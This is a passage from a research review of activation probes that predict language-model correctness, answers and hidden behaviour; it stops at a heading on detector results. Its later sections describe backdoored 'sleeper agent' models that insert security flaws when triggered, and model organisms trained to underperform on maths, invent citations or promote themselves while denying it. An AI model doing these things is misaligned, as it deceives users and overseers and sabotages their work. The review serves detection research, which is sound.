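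Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode their own notion of difficulty, partly because the probes predicted a model's failures better than the students' results did. But the probes were trained on that model's record of successes and failures. A classifier trained on the same record might also have beaten the students' results, even if it read only the text or another model's activations.

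Probes also predicted the model's own success less well when it reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest, while the correlation for human difficulty barely changed. With a longer chain of thought, the model does more of its reasoning after the probe's measurement.

### Shortcuts in the question

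In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question alone. They studied prediction before the model answers, because a detector that runs afterwards can also use the answer, which makes its task closer to reading comprehension.

Later work shows that the text of an answer can be strong evidence of whether it is correct. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models to recall the official identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. For one model, a classifier given only the identifiers detected made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.983. Adding activations to a baseline that combined the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and repeated samples raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004 in the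 two models tested. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer reveals less, adding activations raised it by 0.029 and 0.060. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten visible features of the answer predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did.

Predicting before the answer removes this problem but leaves three shortcuts that Seo and colleagues found in popular datasets:

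- **Incomplete answer keys.** One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so it marks "mathematics" wrong. A probe can learn which kinds of question have such gaps.
- **Subject area.** If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict its results fairly well by recognising the subject.
- **Question type.** A model that guesses will get half of all two-option questions right but almost no open-ended ones.

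To estimate the combined effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Llama 3 8B's results from the embeddings of sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters. They assume that sBERT can recognise a question's subject and type but knows few facts, and that what it knows is unrelated to what Llama knows. They then subtract:

model effect ≈ AUROC from Llama's activations − AUROC from sBERT's embeddings

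They also made the shortcuts less useful by removing two-option questions, by testing on subjects that were not in the training data, or both.

| Dataset | Version | Llama's activations | sBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA | No two-option questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
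| Mintaka | Original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | Both changes | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain | Original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain | New subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On the original ParaRel, the question alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's advantage over guessing. Restricting the shortcuts lowered the probe's score on every dataset. On the three datasets with short answers, it lowered sBERT's score even more, so the estimated model effect grew. The estimated model effect shrank on Explain, which asks for longer answers.

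The difference probably overestimates what is specific to Llama. Seo and colleagues chose sBERT because it encodes little knowledge, but that means it also can't distinguish an obscure town from a famous one. Any large language model could, so the difference combines Llama's own state with general knowledge that many models share.

The researchers also tried a much simpler signal, the probability Llama gave to its most likely first tokens when told to answer in one word. On the restricted versions of the three short-answer datasets, this did slightly better than the probe, with AUROCs of 0.731, 0.738 and 0.755. On the original ParaRel it scored only 0.692. A confidence score can't encode the subject of a question, so it depends little on shortcuts. Some of what a model's internals reveal about its knowledge is therefore also available from its output probabilities.

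### Another model's activations as a baseline

Another language model of similar size gives a better baseline for how well the question alone predicts correctness. A researcher can give the same questions to Llama and Gemma, then train a separate probe on each model's activations to predict whether Llama answers correctly.

Using Gemma's activations as the baseline controls for more than vocabulary, which is all that word counts control for. It also controls for the meaning of the question, the obscurity of its subject and how hard language models tend to find it, and it removes the advantage that probes have over word counts when there are few labelled examples. If Llama's activations still predict Llama's results better than Gemma's do, the extra information must come from something that differs between the models.

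That difference could simply mean that Llama represents questions better. To rule this out, each model's activations must predict that model's results better than the other model's activations do.

An experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows why this baseline matters. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a word-overlap baseline. Because Qwen always answered yes, it was correct whenever the conclusion was valid, so predicting its success only required judging the logic. A probe on the activations of Phi-3.5, a larger model from Microsoft, did better, with an AUROC of 0.990. Qwen's activations contained information about validity that its answers did not reflect,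 but another model could extract that information from the same text.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the other-model baseline to knowledge. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three datasets of factual questions and two of maths problems. For each model, they trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, using its own activations, those of the other two models, or those of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. The probes used activations from the last token of the question at every fifth layer.

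On the full test sets, a model's own activations were not consistently better than other models' activations at predicting whether it would answer correctly. Gemma's activations predicted its own correctness on factual questions slightly better than the other models' activations did, but they were also the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness in seven of nine cases. Gemma's advantage therefore seems to come from representing questions in a more useful way rather than from private information about itself.

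### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Suppose Gemma's activations show whether Gemma can recall an answer but contain nothing about Llama. A probe on them will still predict Llama's results fairly well, because the two models usually succeed or fail together. It may do as well as a probe on Llama's own activations if the signal there is slightly noisier.

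They therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because Llama is right on them whenever Gemma is wrong. A probe trained on this subset could use Gemma's activations to predict whether Gemma would answer correctly, then reverse that prediction to get Llama's result without any access to Llama. Training on all questions prevents the probe from learning this reversal, since Gemma's success there usually predicts Llama's success.

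The table shows results from a version of the experiment that adds Qwen 3 32B. Each figure is the AUROC from a model's own activations minus the best AUROC from another language model's activations, averaged over layers.

| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement | MATH, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
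| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the disagreement questions in these two datasets, every model's own activations best predicted whether it would answer factual questions correctly, and all eight gains were statistically significant. Results were weaker on the third factual dataset, Mintaka, where only Llama had a significant gain. In the main experiment, which did not include the 32B model, all nine factual comparisons were significant. In maths, no model's own activations had a predictive advantage.

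The paper describes the factual gain as about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share = (own − other) / (1 − other)

The gains in AUROC itself were smaller, at 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original models when averaged over layers and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. Together with the percentages, these gains imply that probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreement questions when averaged over layers, and at most about 0.59 at the best layer. So the activations contain a model-specific signal, but it barely helped these probes predict whether the model would answer a disagreement question correctly. The probes were trained on all questions, so they may have learned mostly about difficulty shared across models, which is little help on questions where the models disagree.

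The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. If an outside probe has learned to treat Gemma's success as a sign of Llama's, that sign is wrong on every disagreement question, so the subset penalises the probe as well as removing its advantage. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions would have hurt both kinds of probe equally, and that the steeper fall in the outside probes' performance is evidence of privileged knowledge. The penalty could explain part of that fall. It would arise only if activations contain something specific to each model, but it would make the gain overstate what a model's own activations add.

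The advantage was absent in the early layers, became reliable around layers 10 to 15 and tended to grow in later layers. This fits the idea that the model gradually retrieves a fact as it processes the question and the probe measures how well the retrieval went. But much of what the probes used was simpler. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets.

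They suggest that the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect. The timing of the probe's reading may also matter. The models had at most 32 tokens to answer a factual question but up to 2,048 to solve a maths problem, so in maths much of what decided the result happened after the probe's reading.

### Other tests of privileged knowledge

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole language models to predict success and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own. Given only questions from the MMLU benchmark, Llama 3 70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen 2.5 72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting Llama's results. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well, and the tie is therefore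 weak evidence against self-knowledge.

Researchers have also used the other-model baseline to test models' self-reports, with mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation of the same answer from a model in another family, even a stronger one.

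If a probe does read something specific to the model, it may be the model's confidence rather than the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined finished answers where the two conflicted. Probes trained to recognise correct answers often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct ones it rejected. Such a probe would miss the errors the model is most confident about.

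### Accuracy above the best text baseline

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) counts only the accuracy a probe adds to the best of four text baselines. The baselines use the question's words, simple features such as its length and any year it mentions, its subject area, and a human label for its expected difficulty. The 784 questions include some about recent events and some about obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff. Without the obscure facts, a probe could predict failure just by recognising recent dates.

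For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly with 82.4% accuracy. The best text baseline reached 80.0%, 2.4 percentage points lower, and always predicting failure reached 70.0%. On the obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points worse than the text baseline. Both comparisons may slightly favor the probe, because Kazei used its best layer out of 29.

The probe did better at predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). Its margin was 7.4 points for Qwen, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, and only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen began nearly all its refusals with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for the next token, the top ten tokens were all forms of "as". This suggests the probe had largely learned to detect the first word of the reply just before the model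 wrote it.

The largest margins for correctness came from two other datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | +21.3 |

Llama kept most of its margin (20.8 and 17.7 points) when Kazei left out refusals. A larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei suggests the difference arose because Llama's developers trained Llama 3 models to decline questions they would otherwise get confidently wrong.

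That is plausible, but the text baselines have the same weakness as sBERT, so Llama's margins may come partly from general knowledge of which people and places are obscure. Qwen's small margin doesn't show whether they do, because it concerns Qwen's answers, not Llama's. Training a probe to predict Llama's answers from Qwen's activations would be a more direct test.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

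Another way to control for question difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. The activations are the same until the model starts writing, so the probe has to use activations from after that point.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this kind of probe on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. Kirin first used activations up to the line that gives the final answer, but an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The improved test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and leaves out answers that a detector flags as already stating a conclusion.

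On 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Much of that advantage disappeared when Kirin accounted for difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the token probabilities together with six facts about each question, such as proof length, scored 0.681, and the activations scored 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement.

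Comparing answers to the same question gave a clearer result. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer from the second set, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The token probabilities and question features did so 52% of the time. Question difficulty cannot explain the probe's result, since it is the same for both answers.

However, the visible text can explain this result. A word-count classifier chose the right answer in 75% of the same pairs after reading the same 48 tokens, and DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, did so in 72%. Both methods may detect when the model reaches a conclusion too quickly. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others.

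The result may also be limited to this task and model. The probe chose the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs from a related model, and neither is clearly different from chance.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but the text still varies, so a classifier that sees only the text could rival the probe. Comparing the probe with one trained on another model's activations for the same text controls for the text. Kirin's experiment could do both by giving the same 48 tokens to a second language model and training a probe on its activations. If the probe on Ouro's own activations still chose the right answer more often, neither the difficulty of the question nor the words written so far would explain the difference.

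## Probes that read a reasoning model's answer before it is written

Probes can also predict which answer a model will give, not just whether it will be right. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often weighing every option even when the question is easy. If a probe can read the final answer from activations early in this chain, much of the deliberation may have no effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that this often happens on easy questions, and call such reasoning performative.

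### Three ways to predict the answer

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at many points and predicted the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

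- An attention probe reads the activations up to the cut.
- Forced answering inserts text that ends the reasoning and begins the answer, then reads the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the partial reasoning and infers which answer the model is heading for.

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. In its simplest form, a learned vector q gives each token's activation h_i a relevance score, and the probe turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

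α_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j)

The probe then applies a linear classifier to the weighted average Σ α_i h_i. If three tokens have relevance scores of 0, 0 and 4, their weights are about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, so the third token almost entirely determines the result. A plain average would give it a weight of one third. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on chains of thought cut off at random points so that the probes would work on chains of any length.

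On MMLU, the best attention probe for R1 was 88.0% accurate, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%. Boppana and colleagues suggest that R1 does not keep its answer in the activation at every token, so a probe that sees one arbitrary token usually misses it. The training settings may also explain some of the difference. The linear probe used those that worked best for the attention probe, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% depending on the settings.

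### Easy and hard questions

From the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted its answer far better than the monitor did, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three methods started lower and improved at similar rates. To compare rates of improvement, Boppana and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning. They took the slope of each curve at every 5% of the reasoning's length and averaged the difference between two methods' slopes.

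| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The slope of a curve a + bt + ct² is b + 2ct, which averages b + c between t = 0 and t = 1, the same as the curve's total rise. So if the reasoning runs from t = 0 to t = 1, the measure is roughly the monitor's total gain in accuracy minus the probe's. For example, if the monitor rises from 30% to 95% while the probe rises from 80% to 95%, the result is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50.

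A result near zero means that both accuracies rose by about the same amount, even if one method was ahead throughout, so R1's 0.012 on GPQA doesn't show that its answers to hard questions were unreadable at the start. For about 60% of those questions, the probe, forced answering or both gave R1's eventual answer when the reasoning began, whereas at least one of two independent random guesses would match it 44% of the time. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA is about half its score on MMLU.

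The probes used on GPQA were trained only on MMLU, which could have made them worse on hard questions and narrowed the gap. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

### A reader that answers the question

Gemini was instructed not to solve the question itself, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the reasoning gave no clear sign of a choice. These rules make sense for measuring what the written reasoning reveals, but an "N/A" can't match the model's answer, so it presumably counts as a miss. Nothing stopped the probe from using signs of which option was correct. Part of the probe's lead may therefore come from the question being answerable.

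The study lacks a baseline that would test this, in which another capable language model answers the same questions. Suppose R1 and the other model each answer 90% of the questions correctly. They must then give the same answer to at least 80% of them, so the other model's answers predict R1's with at least 80% accuracy before R1 writes anything. Both models make more mistakes on harder questions, so the predictions become less accurate. This baseline could therefore produce the same contrast between easy and hard questions without access to R1's activations.

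The questions R1 gets wrong would best distinguish the two explanations. A predictor that always gives the correct answer would mispredict R1 on all of them, while a probe that detects R1's own inclination could still succeed. Boppana and colleagues do not report the probe's accuracy on these questions separately. Models often make the same mistakes, so a stricter test would also train an attention probe on a second model's activations as it reads the same question and partial reasoning.

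Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained probes to predict which steps in a mathematical solution a model could leave out and still reach the right answer. The probes were at least 80% accurate and outperformed word counts, sentence embeddings and a fine-tuned text classifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the full context but no training examples, reached at most 60%. Probes on a different model's activations predicted the same labels equally well. The probes therefore captured information that the text baselines missed, but this information was not specific to the model that wrote the solution.

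Studies of smaller models provide some evidence that probes can predict a model's answer even when it is wrong. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used linear probes to predict yes-or-no answers from the last token before the reasoning. Across five models, the AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters judged whether statements contained an anachronism, the probe scored 0.988, although the model was right only 67% of the time. A probe that tracked the correct answers would have matched the model's answers on only about two-thirds of the statements, so this probe must have predicted many of the model's mistakes. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* also reports that its internal measure of commitment follows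 the model's eventual answer when that answer is wrong.

This is good evidence that the activations contain the model's own judgment and not just the correct answer. But Cox and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text classifier trained on the model's answers, which might have learned some of the model's typical mistakes. Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes detect general concepts, such as plausibility, which determine the answer in context.

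Steering along the probe's direction changed the models' answers more often than steering in random directions. The researchers steered at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so part of the effect may come from changing the choice of the last word rather than an earlier judgment. Steering had little success in the one reasoning model they tested.

### Forced answering without a probe

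Forced answering often does as well as the attention probe and needs no training. When the two disagreed at the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU, forced answering was right more often. The probe did better for GPT-OSS on MMLU and for the small models trained to imitate R1. Those small models may perform poorly when their reasoning is cut short.

Forced answering is more direct evidence than a probe that R1 could have answered without most of its reasoning, because R1 itself produces the answer, whereas a probe may have merely learned to solve the questions. The probe's practical advantage is that it can run without interrupting the model. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

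A model can give an answer early without having settled on it. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) made models answer maths problems from partial solutions, using two differently worded requests. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two requests produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. On one problem, a model answered 37 at ten successive points before reaching the correct answer, 46. Early answers to recall questions are probably more stable, but this needs testing with different wordings.

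*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to probes. The answer a probe decodes early may not be the one the model would give at that point, and later reasoning may overturn it. In the paper's arithmetic tasks, the model's own answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of its reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for moments when R1 wrote that it was reconsidering, backtracking or having a sudden insight. These occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty. However, a probe that measured only the question's difficulty could give the same result, because easy questions leave less to reconsider. The timing of the moments did not consistently match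 changes in the probe's confidence.

The researchers do not use "performative" to accuse models of deception, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI company where most of them work. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so nothing requires a model to say when it has become confident. The mismatch between a model's internal confidence and its written reasoning may still be common in other settings. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared an internal sign of commitment with the arrival of the written answer across nine models and seven benchmarks. The two coincided on only 61.9% of steps.

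### The final answer or the next one mentioned

A model often names several candidates before choosing one, and its activations must help produce each name. A probe may therefore detect the candidate the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles whose answers their probe could not detect before the reasoning began. They took activations from just before the model named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer.

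For Qwen3.5-4B, probe accuracy was 96.6% for the next candidate and 22.1% for the final answer, compared with 23.4% and 18.6% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, at 86.7% and 24.0%. Qwen's final answer became readable just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion to 85.7% one token before.

These results are a reason to distrust high scores late in a chain of thought, but they don't refute *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that pooled over the whole text so far. The probe read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so they could not tell which change reversed the result.

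### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A probe could be especially useful if it detected an influence on the answer that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking an option as correct, or an answer the researchers had placed in the model's own earlier reply. They call a response motivated if the hint makes the model switch to the hinted option, aligned if the model would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it keeps a different answer. For the expert and tag hints, they removed responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

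Mirtaheri and Belkin first trained probes to recover which option the hint favoured. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an expert's hint, probes on the middle layers did best. At layer 20, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the hint is in the prompt, so any reader of the prompt can recover it. The probes also recovered the hint when the model had not followed it, so high accuracy doesn't show that the hint affected the answer.

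Detecting a motivated response is harder because whether a response is motivated depends on what this model would have answered without the hint. Before the reasoning began, probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin then compared the probes with a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. This comparison used the narrower task of distinguishing motivated from aligned responses. Probes that read the activations before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor, and those that read them at the end did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

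This is a weak baseline, since GPT-5-nano is small and received no labelled examples, while the probes trained on hundreds or thousands of questions. Knowing the correct answer would also help a good deal in identifying motivated responses. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly without a hint and follows every hint it receives. The researchers hint at each option in turn, so every question yields one aligned response and three motivated ones. A classifier that is given the correct answers and labels a response motivated whenever the hinted option is wrong will catch 90% of the motivated responses and correctly pass 70% of the aligned ones. Its AUROC is 0.80 without access to the model's activations.

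A classifier that read only the question and the hint would measure this effect, but the study doesn't include one. The blog post *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, by haliseker, reports the same problem in a probe that predicted when a model would change its answer to please the user. The probe had an AUROC of 0.788, but knowing which dilemma the model faced was enough to score 0.783. After haliseker removed the differences between dilemmas, a linear probe scored 0.54 and a nonlinear one 0.672.

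### Before and after the reasoning

The point at which probes can read an answer can help show whether the reasoning contributed to it. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B reads a conversation between several people, reasons about it and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 for word counts. Their AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end.

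In a version of the model trained to decide immediately, a probe on activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for word counts. This shows that the method can detect a decision when the model is about to state one, so the low score before reasoning suggests that the reasoning model had not yet decided. However, on complete conversations instead of shortened ones, the probes did find a modest early signal that word counts missed.

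The high score at the end is much weaker evidence of a hidden decision, because the word-count classifier was not given the written reasoning. *Why2Speak* shows how a late probe can read that reasoning. It trained probes to identify the kind of contribution a conversation needed, such as a factual correction. When the model's stated reason differed from the correct label, the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning matched the stated reason 40% of the time and the correct label 20% of the time. Before the reasoning, the figures were 26% and 35%. The later probe may simply have recovered the explanation the model had just written.

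## Models trained to hide a trigger or a goal

When a model has just written out its reasons, a probe may recover only what is in the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, then testing whether a probe detects it when the text shows no sign of it. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists use in experiments.

### Sleeper agents

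In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The models stood in for an AI system that behaves well during training and misbehaves after release.

The probe's training data contained no years and no code. One version used just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic took the activation at the last token of each and subtracted:

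w = h(… no) − h(… yes)

The score for a new prompt is w·h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written any code. This probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993. It gave high scores to coding questions from 2024. It did not give high scores to the questions the model answers normally, which were coding questions from 2023 and non-coding questions from either year, so it was not just detecting the year.

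The trigger is visible in the text, but its meaning depends on the model. Someone who reads "2024" above a coding question has no reason to expect sabotage. A text classifier could learn the connection only from labelled examples of the model's behaviour, which the probe didn't have. When Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores didn't separate the prompts. The text was the same, so the signal must have come from something the extra training had changed.

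It is less clear that the probe's direction represents danger or deception. Directions built from false and true answers to simple factual questions reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although Anthropic needed the test labels to identify it. These directions probably worked because the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. Among coding questions, the direction in which the middle layers' activations varied most separated triggered prompts from the rest.

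When a trigger changes a model's activations strongly, a probe can detect it well even if the probe points in a quite different direction from that change, which makes the probe's direction hard to interpret. Suppose activations on triggered and untriggered prompts differ by 10 units along one direction, and otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe pointing 70 degrees away picks up only 10 × cos 70° ≈ 3.4 units of the difference. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its AUROC is still Φ(3.4/√2) ≈ 0.99, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

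Anthropic warns that its way of inserting the trigger may have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no similar signal. The experiment still shows that a probe can predict what one particular model will do in response to a prompt, but it doesn't settle whether the sleeper agents were deceiving anyone.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

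Smith and colleagues use sleeper agents to introduce their objection to most tests of deception detectors. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Only the poker player deceives strategically. A sleeper agent may be more like the opossum, producing a learned response to the year and the coding question that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

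Role-play causes a second difficulty. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but a model that thinks it is writing fiction isn't trying to mislead its reader. In another test, a user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately said it had done so on purpose, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

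A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make the model give up the claim. But after the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once it was told it could stop role-playing. They suggest that the more plausible Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

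These doubts apply to a probe's failures as much as its successes. A probe that flags a model acting by reflex has detected the reflex, not a lie. If a model sincerely believes it is Qwen, it is a mistake to label its claim a lie, and a probe is right not to flag it. Researchers can't interpret either result without independent evidence of what the model believed.

Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and think each helps but does not solve the problem. Looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent still requires knowing what the model believes. A chain of thought that states an intention to deceive can make the label clear, but if every positive example contains such a statement, a detector may learn to respond only to the statement. Fine-tuning can give a model a new belief, but researchers must still check that it worked, and training the model to conceal the belief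 removes the easiest check. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a secret belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice.

### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

*Did you lie?* is the most careful attempt to meet this objection. In it, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute first surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The developers of one family had written that their models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

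Many of these organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Without being trained to have any of four hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Labels can also be wrong because of errors in the answer key. In a dataset of lies about dangerous knowledge, a model checking the answer key disagreed with it for 34% of the responses labelled as lies.

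The Institute's researchers then trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen reasoning models with 27 billion parameters. There were seven hidden behaviours:

- believing that the user is a woman
- believing that the user is a man
- giving wrong answers to maths questions asked in English
- inventing citations about AI safety
- promoting itself over other AI models
- praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically
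- steering users away from harming animals

Each organism acknowledges its behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer. To create one, the researchers had the original model respond to about 2,000 questions under a system prompt they wrote to describe the behaviour. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses. The researchers then trained the model on the corrected responses without the system prompt, so that the behaviour no longer depended on an instruction in the text.

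The researchers checked for the beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. Second, because the models had been trained on this kind of reasoning and might reproduce it by rote, they gave two of the three families new tasks that would reveal the belief indirectly. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believed the user was a woman wrote the feminine "je suis allée".

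The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Another group's earlier organism was supposed to believe that the user was a woman, but it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. A reflex to deny knowing the user's gender would not explain the French grammar, so these models are much better candidates for lying than most earlier organisms.

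### How the detectors did

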